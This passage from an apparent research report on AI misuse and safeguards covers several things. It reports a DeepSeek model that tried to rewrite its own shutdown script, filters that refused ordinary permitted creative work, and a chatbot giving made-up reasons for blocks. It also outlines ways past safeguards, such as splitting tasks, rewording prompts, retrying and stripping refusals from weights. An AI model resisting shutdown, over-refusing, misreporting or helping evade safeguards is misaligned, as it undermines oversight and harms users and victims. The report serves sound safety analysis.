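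Sora did worse overall, mainly because of the teenage smoking theme. Without that theme, the totals would be 16 and 13 out of 40, too close to rank the two products.

The contrast between each company's image and video tools is more striking. OpenAI's image tool made no harmful pictures, but its video tool failed on 52% of requests. Google's image tool failed on 64% and its video tool on 30%. The researchers adapted the prompts for video, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the gap is a good reason not to judge a company's video tool by its chatbot.

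Fake news footage is harder to filter than scenes of teenagers smoking. A clip of a minister announcing a resignation may contain nothing violent, sexual or otherwise suspicious, and is harmful because the event never happened. A filter can block well-known faces, but it can't easily tell satire or drama from a hoax. It also has little to detect when a clip shows an invented flood or riot with no famous people in it. Chu and colleagues warn that products that did well on their health themes may not do well on other harms, and that those that did badly may do better on political disinformation.

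Voice cloning causes a similar problem. Potapov points out that adding it to a text product immediately creates a new risk of impersonation. A sentence such as "I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?" is harmless in most voices, but can be part of a fraud when spoken in a clone of a daughter's voice. Nothing in the text would justify blocking it, so the important check is whether the owner of the voice agreed to the cloning. A company could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the voice sample. This would make it harder to clone someone from an old recording, but it wouldn't prevent misuse of tools that skip the check.

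A criminal can also spread the work over several products. Potapov describes a chain in which one tool writes a manipulative script, another imitates a trusted person's voice, and a third generates a picture to use as false evidence. Each company sees only its own part, which may look innocent. The Tech Coalition runs a program through which companies warn each other about such users. Potapov reports that it has supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions, a total that covers online child sexual exploitation generally, not just AI tools.

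### Grok's image tool in 2026

In the best-known failure of an image safeguard, users needed only a photo and a few words of instruction to get sexualized pictures of real people, including children, from the Grok chatbot. X, the social network owned by xAI, made Grok free for all its users in December 2024 and later added new image features. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, users documented on December 25, 2025, that Grok would produce prohibited pictures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites research by the campaign group CCDH, which estimated from a random sample of Grok's pictures that it had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children.

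CNN reported that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had personally intervened to block safeguards on Grok's image features, according to Dataconomy's *EU and UK eye investigations into X over Grok’s lack of safeguards* (2026). If that is accurate, the safeguards were missing because of his decision, not a technical failure.

Regulators reacted quickly. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave X until January 9 to explain itself (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026). On January 8, the European Commission ordered xAI to keep all its documents about Grok. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot (The Express Tribune, 2026).

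X changed the tool in two stages. By January 9, it had limited image generation and editing to paying users, according to *Can X be captured by European online safety rules* (Brandstätter and Figueiredo, 2026). This probably reduced the number of pictures and made the people behind them easier to identify, but paying users could still make them.

In the second stage, on January 14, X announced that the Grok account on its network could no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Because this block depends on the user's location, it doesn't protect a victim in a country with a ban from a user in a country without one.

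The new limits also had gaps. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) describes them as covering all Grok users. But *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, January 16, 2026) describes reports that people could still get prohibited images by rewording their requests or using the separate Grok app, which rules for the Grok account on X do not restrict. These reports do not show how often the limits failed.

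The formal investigations have taken much longer than the fixes. Ofcom (2026) opened its case on January 12 and kept it open after X announced the new limits, to find out what had gone wrong. It was still publishing updates in October. The European Commission announced a separate investigation on January 26 in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before making Grok's features available in the EU.

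That question matters more than whether X eventually fixed the tool. An obvious test is to ask the tool to alter a photo of a real person in a prohibited way, and this should have revealed the problem before the public used it. Testers have to design such checks carefully when they involve children. Potapov advises companies to involve lawyers first and to avoid prompts meant to produce abuse material, since making or handling it can itself be illegal.

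An EU ban on AI tools that create fake nude images took effect in early December 2026. US and UK rules now require platforms to remove intimate fakes within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of fake sexual images of members of the European Parliament. Removal limits the damage but, like a watermark, it comes after someone has made the picture. Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's existing rules also rely too much on victims to find and report the images. They want regulators to act earlier and to hold app stores, payment firms and website hosts responsible too.

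Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of those it has. The Grok case supports the argument for enforcement, since the Commission could open its investigation under an existing law. But enforcement against X would do little about the small, often offshore websites where Shultz and colleagues found most of the harm.

### Unclear rules and blocked legitimate work

Stricter safeguards would have prevented many of the Grok images, but strict safeguards also block honest users. To study this problem, Gao and colleagues, the Chicago researchers, read the published late-2024 rules of 14 products that generate text or images. They also analyzed 130 Reddit discussions, with 3,839 comments, in which people described being blocked while writing fiction or making art with one of six products.

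The rules covered most kinds of harmful content, but companies often scattered them over several pages. The rules for all 14 products prohibited attempts to get around restrictions, and the rules for 12 made users responsible for what they created. Only five products had clear instructions for appealing without legal action, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts, not blocked pictures.

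Users complained that filters reacted to single words. One user could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the word also has a violent meaning. Others said that ordinary pictures of children triggered filters for child abuse. Refusals could also seem arbitrary, as when Copilot's image tool refused to draw a wedding of Batman and Catwoman but agreed to draw one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes.

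The explanations users received often made things worse. Some products gave only a generic notice that the user had broken a rule. When people asked a chatbot why it had blocked a picture, it sometimes gave a made-up reason, because a separate filter had made the decision and the chatbot had no record of why. One user waited five months to recover an account after a ban related to DALL·E. Another stopped using ChatGPT's image tool for fear of setting off arbitrary warnings.

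These accounts show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are, because people are more likely to post about a frustrating refusal than about a picture that came out as expected. Alibaba's test gives a better idea of the rate, though it covers different products. Outside filters interfered with about one in ten harmless requests in that test.

The discussions are even weaker evidence about malicious use, because people who succeed in making abusive pictures have good reason not to describe them on a public forum. Gao and colleagues found that the safeguards generally blocked malicious requests, but they based this finding on examples that users had shared.

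The study recommends clearer rules, better appeals and, where possible, warnings instead of outright blocks. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, it also recommends publishing lists of banned words. Clearer explanations and faster appeals would help honest users at little risk. Publishing the lists is more questionable, because attackers would also learn which words to avoid. If a filter is so simple that publishing its list would defeat it, a better filter is probably the right solution for both honest users and attackers.

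Reviews of AI apps show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55% of the reviews that discussed content rules were dissatisfied, and 28% were positive. 23% complained that filters blocked mature or violent stories, while only 6% said the filters let too much through. A company that followed its reviews would loosen its safeguards, but reviews come from users and may leave out other people the app harms, such as those shown in fake pictures.

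## Models whose weights can be downloaded

X was able to restrict Grok's image tool about two weeks after the first complaints because the model ran on computers X controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and its filters, account checks and monitoring no longer apply. If it later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a better version, but it can't recall the old one or find out who has it.

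A skilled user can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, and doing so cost less than $200 in one experiment, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the resulting increase in dangerous capability the safety gap. They found a wider gap in larger models, probably because smaller models have less dangerous knowledge to withhold.

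Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, for example through DeepSeek's own app or another firm that hosts the model. A host can add its own filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. This is a different problem from misuse, but it gives some idea of how much protection can be lost when people run a downloaded model without those filters.

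### Terrorism requests to intact and altered models

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that counters terrorists' use of the internet. In 2026 it tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two were copies that other people had already modified to remove refusals.

The testers graded nearly 2,500 replies, or about 90 per model. They sent each prompt once, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The prompts covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse and came in three versions: the user admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

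| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Replies that began with a refusal or warning, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Compliance when the user admitted a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two altered copies | 89% and 100% |

The altered copies lowered the average only slightly. If every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time, so most of the failures came from models with their refusals intact. Those models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as avoiding detection and planning operations.

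Among unaltered models, safety depended more on how the developer had trained the model than on whether it was open or closed. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. But Falcon3's result applies only to unaltered copies.

To judge uplift, the testers compared each reply with the results of automated web searches for the same information. The searches were meant to match what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. About a third of the replies gave meaningful help beyond that. The testers also considered accuracy for replies about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. On these topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

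The undercover tests had no such comparison. Still, an automated search may find less than a determined person would, which would make the uplift look larger than it is. The counts of 15 and nine also don't show how often each model failed, because one bad answer was enough for a model to be counted.

The 89% and 100% figures measure willingness to help, and altered copies can be less competent than the originals. Hadley says removing refusals from the largest models may not work and often makes them perform worse. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a capable model that sometimes refuses and a compliant one that makes more mistakes.

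### How open models compare before anyone alters them

Of the 24 models in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from a family of open-weight models, at 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to break the first model and nine to break the second. These two models are the extremes, so they don't show how a typical open model compares with a typical closed one.

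*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as agents. Some of those tests check whether an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about misuse.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has examined several Chinese open-weight models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing exploits, without an openly malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to have depended on whether a request sounded malicious, so an attacker who leaves out the motive might not need a jailbreak.

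GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded files but tested the US models with their makers' filters on, so the comparison reflects what the public could use but can't show whose training was better. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it didn't test copies with the refusals removed.

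CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The testers had switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help.

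DeepSeek's models have done badly as well. According to an article in Just Security, one of them complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Since these models help so readily even with their safeguards intact, removing their refusals may give attackers little extra help with many cyberattacks. It probably matters more for biology and explosives, where developers have trained models to refuse more often.

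### Image generators on a user's own computer

People who run an image generator themselves can leave out the separate filters on prompts and pictures. In Alibaba's test of InGuard, such filters reduced the share of test requests that produced unsafe pictures from about half to 3% or less. A generator can therefore seem well protected on a company's website but have very little protection on a home computer.

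Removing harmful pictures from the training data gives more lasting protection than a filter, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further on new pictures. Developers also can't reliably require visible labels or watermarks, because users control the software that adds them.

Image generators are also often small enough to run on a good home computer, whereas the largest language models need expensive equipment. Hardware may therefore be less of an obstacle for someone who wants to make abusive pictures of a classmate than for someone who wants a top model for hacking.

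### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still contains it. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning that knowledge by removing selected documents before training.

In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Defenses added after training were more than ten times easier to overcome.

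However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This is a serious limit on filtering as a safeguard for modern chatbots, which can search the web and read long documents. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Developers of specialized biology software sometimes filter its training data for safety. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI systems may increasingly help users restore what the developers removed. One company's chatbot could therefore make another company's filtering less effective.

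Filtering is even harder to apply to hacking. The material that teaches a model to find and fix software flaws also teaches it to exploit them, so removing that material would make the model worse at programming and at defending software. Filtering for fraud would require removing ordinary persuasive writing.

Developers have also tried to train refusals that resist removal. Hadley says that no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to make refusals inseparable from a model's useful abilities, and cites a May 2026 study that found current defenses vulnerable to simple attacks. So the best current evidence is for filtering narrow kinds of knowledge, mainly in biology.

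A developer can also measure the worst case before releasing a model. Hadley knew of no developer that had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards from a major open-weight release, but OpenAI had done something similar. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk.

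That was good evidence that gpt-oss would not give attackers a dangerous new ability when it was released. It is weaker evidence about the risk several years later, because people can keep improving a downloaded model with methods that didn't exist when its maker tested it.

### DeepSeek's rules for future releases

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it would release weights. It will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

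| Tier | Capability in an area of risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above those models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

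DeepSeek will also test models without the filters used on its website and developer interface, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These tests will show how a downloaded model behaves better than tests of the app would. But if the testers leave the model's trained refusals in place, they will still underestimate what a copy altered to remove those refusals could do.

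The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If a rival published the weights of a very dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1, where the rules are lightest. DeepSeek could argue that its release would add little risk because attackers already had a better model. Each company could argue the same, and together their releases would give attackers more models to choose from.

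The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases draws its members from DeepSeek's teams, including management and product staff, though it may invite outsiders. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether DeepSeek has applied the rules strictly.

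### The case for openness and the problem of the weakest model

Users of open-weight models can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and keep using the same version if the company changes or withdraws it. Independent researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety research. A joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they cost little, are easy to customize and perform almost as well as the best closed models.

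Open models can also help defenders when other products refuse. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading US models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers and many hospitals don't. Vetted access to closed models could give defenders some of the same benefits,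 but only if they were vetted before the attack started.

The main argument against openness is that an attacker needs only one capable model that will assist. The barrier to a given task is therefore the easiest way to get help from any model that can do it. FAR.AI gave *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

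If so, the safeguards on closed models matter most for tasks that open models can't yet do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind overall. For hacking, the UK institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) later put it at the upper end of that range, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Either way, strong safeguards on closed models mostly delay attackers, which gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models.

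Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only a few closed models had completed it before. If the model's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, with no company watching for repeated attempts. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success in ten attempts, and the simulation had no active defenders.

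The weakest-model argument can also be overstated. It assumes that attackers compare models and can run the best one for their purpose, but many people will use the chatbot they know, and Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer. People wouldn't need to run it themselves if someone with enough computing power offered an altered copy as an online service, so Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run such copies at scale.

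## Records of real misuse

The testers described so far meant no harm. Evidence about people who did mean harm comes mainly from AI companies' reports on accounts they banned, police and court files, and answers that regulators demanded. In many of these cases, the offender got useful help before anyone intervened.

### Who the companies caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

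Several of the misuse cases involved hacking. A French-speaking activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop attack tools and to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. A group that Anthropic ties to Russian state espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

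The activist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that identify customers on the developer interface. The requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners, and checks on who holds an account do little to stop misuse by someone else.

Anthropic is unusually frank about how its safeguards performed:

| Case | What the safeguards did | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
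| Iranian malware developer | Refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split up the work | Built spyware and phishing tools |
| Chinese police and security offices | Refused one request, then gave in; in another case, complied over many sessions | Produced daily reports on dissidents and guidance on controlling ten named citizens |
| Operators of fake dating apps | Almost never refused | AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
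| Platform serving virus researchers | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation | The operator was back within days of the ban |
| Bird flu researcher | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models | Early planning, with mostly clerical help |

The engineers in Yemen and the Iranian developer both divided their projects into pieces that looked innocent. The dating apps' instructions to Claude resembled ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In its investigations, OpenAI (2025) focuses on patterns in a user's behavior rather than isolated exchanges.

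The virus case began when a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. After the ban, the operator opened new accounts and changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

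A ban can also come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the design but didn't stop the surveillance.

Companies find some cases with outside help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public information among its sources. A tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group led the company to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude had refused to name real people as militants, but the station was already broadcasting the operation's other material every day.

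Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. These hackers may differ from those Anthropic missed, because someone who asks for malware is probably easier to detect than someone who asks how a company's network is organized.

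OpenAI's cases include fraud as well as propaganda. In August 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The scammers had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving fake police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to write code, research targets and look up known software flaws. Google disabled accounts associated with the activity it observed (Google, 2026).

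Google can also learn about attacks that didn't involve its own chatbot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both activity in Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google has identified what it believes is the first case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that discovering it early may have prevented this.

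### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The Russian one targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used the chatbot to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

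NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a hoax whose operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru. They claimed to have tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

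OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The six-level scale measures how far a whole campaign spreads, but the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. AI-generated fakes were a small part of the work. The operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their reports are poor evidence of success.

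The Iranian campaign relied more on AI-written material. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but Antoniuk reports that these got relatively few likes, views or replies.

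Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought the Iranians had gained more, because AI helped them write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish their articles. His judgment is reasonable, though nobody has measured how many articles the Iranians would have placed without ChatGPT.

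OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs to hide their location. The model's refusals probably did little to stop them either, since a real journalist could ask for the same help with an article about the US-Iran conflict. The fake journalists' articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for over a year when OpenAI exposed it.

Most campaigns that the companies describe reached far fewer people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups, probably in China, that tried to influence American arguments about technology. One claimed that data centers were raising families' electricity prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread in either group's case. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a self-described expert community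 based in Israel, and reports relatively small audiences. Anthropic also found that most of the influence content it investigated drew little or no genuine engagement.

### Three attacks that police investigated

On January 1, 2025, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of ammunition and the legality of fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

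If OpenAI's description is accurate, the chatbot answered some of his requests but told him little that he couldn't have found with a search engine, though it may have saved him time. The case is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than the complete attack plans in GAO's undercover tests. Neither the police nor OpenAI announced that the company had flagged his account before the explosion.

In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the FBI said that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research powerful explosives. The defendant died in custody, so no trial tested this account. It seems well established that Bartkus used AI, but it is much less clear whether the program refused any questions or told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

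OpenAI did flag the user in the third case. In June 2025 it banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. The company's systems had detected violent content, and staff considered telling the police but decided that the activity didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI later discovered that the shooter had opened a second account.

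The case shows the limits of account bans as a safeguard against violence, since the user could return and no one outside the company knew about the warning signs. The ban doesn't prove that ChatGPT helped with the attack. Reporting more users to the police might prevent some attacks, but it would also expose many innocent people to investigation, since most alarms about rare threats are false.

### What Australia's regulator made companies disclose

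Companies' threat reports describe the misuse they found but rarely list missing safeguards, which regulators can ask about directly. In October 2025 the Australian eSafety Commissioner required four providers of AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners) to describe how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports their answers for July to September 2025. The answers cover both misuse, such as requests for child abuse material, and harm to the user, such as self-harm.

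| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Checks on prompts and outputs across all models | No gap listed | Not on all outputs | No | No |
| Staff dedicated to safety or moderation | No gap listed | No gap listed | None | None |
| Attack testing on all models | No gap listed | No gap listed | No | No |
| Sent users to help after detecting self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
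| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |

The companies' responses to offenders also varied. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to get child abuse material, a penalty eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai said it reported such material to the authorities. Character.AI reported known abuse material that it detected in prompts, but not new material.

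The report counts in the table could easily mislead. Character.AI confirmed about 190 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation as Chai, but only about five times as many children in eSafety's Australian survey had used Character.AI as had used Chai (5% compared with 1%). This comparison is rough because the survey covers one country and one age group, while the reports are worldwide. Character.AI had only about six times as many confirmed reports of pornography, which is much closer to the difference in use. The far larger gap for child sexual exploitation may reflect how easily people could report it or what each company counted, as well as how much of it there was.

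Nomi had no moderation staff and didn't check all of its models. Companies that check less usually find less misuse, so Nomi's two reports are even weaker evidence that its product was safe.

The notices also led to changes. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, which protects children there but not elsewhere. The other companies had made or planned improvements, including age checks at Character.AI and Nomi. The companies described their own safeguards in their answers, so it would take an outside test to find out how well the new measures work.

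### Why nobody knows the total

A company can publish a case only if it detects it, and it then chooses which cases to publish. If *N* is the total number of operations, *d* the share the company detects and *r* the share of those it publishes, the number the public learns about is

*K* = *N* × *d* × *r*.

Suppose a company publishes 20 cases. If it detects half of all operations and publishes half of those it detects, there were 80 operations in total. If it detects 5% and publishes 10% of those, there were 4,000. The report would look the same either way.

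Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because a rise in bans could mean more offenders, better detection or more users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that offenders sometimes use several AI models, so one company may see only part of an operation.

Researchers could estimate the total number of operations by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a company found 60 operations and outside investigators found 20, with 5 on both lists. The company found a quarter of the investigators' operations, which would suggest that its 60 are a quarter of all operations, for a total of 240. This works only if both groups are looking for the same kind of operation and one group's finding an operation doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Conspicuous operations are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. Companies also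 share tips, so their lists aren't independent.

A company could instead have testers imitate offenders and count how many its monitors catch. GAO did this on a very small scale in its undercover tests of four platforms, which led to one clear suspension.

Bans don't measure failure reliably either. A ban often means that detection worked but prevention failed, as with the dating apps, whose personas had already talked to thousands of people. In the virus researchers' case, though, the classifier had blocked the grant application before Anthropic banned any accounts. The company banned some other accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which isn't in itself an attempt to cause harm.

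### Whether few known attacks mean the safeguards are good enough

In more than a few known attacks, offenders have used chatbots to break into organizations, steal personal records and deceive people at scale. The argument that relies on known attacks being few therefore fails for hacking and fraud. It is more plausible for weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

Even there, a lack of attacks could have causes other than safeguards. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Some may use a product whose maker doesn't look for them. Crediting the safeguards would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without them.

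A short period without attacks is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose nobody carries out a mass-casualty attack with a chatbot's help for three years. If such attacks happened once a year on average, the chance of this would be 5%, so a rate that high would be unlikely. But if they happened once every five years, which would still be unacceptable, the chance would be 55%. The models would also have become much more capable over those three years.

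The products offenders turn to after being blocked are better evidence of how well safeguards work than the small number of known attacks. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models during the period, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. This suggests that the safeguards limited the help some users got.

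However, Fable launched only in June 2026 and was unavailable for part of the summer, so offenders had at most three months to misuse it before the period ended. Anthropic's finding also covers only the misuse it detected. The virus platform's users weren't limited to a weaker Claude model, because the operator could send their blocked questions to another company.
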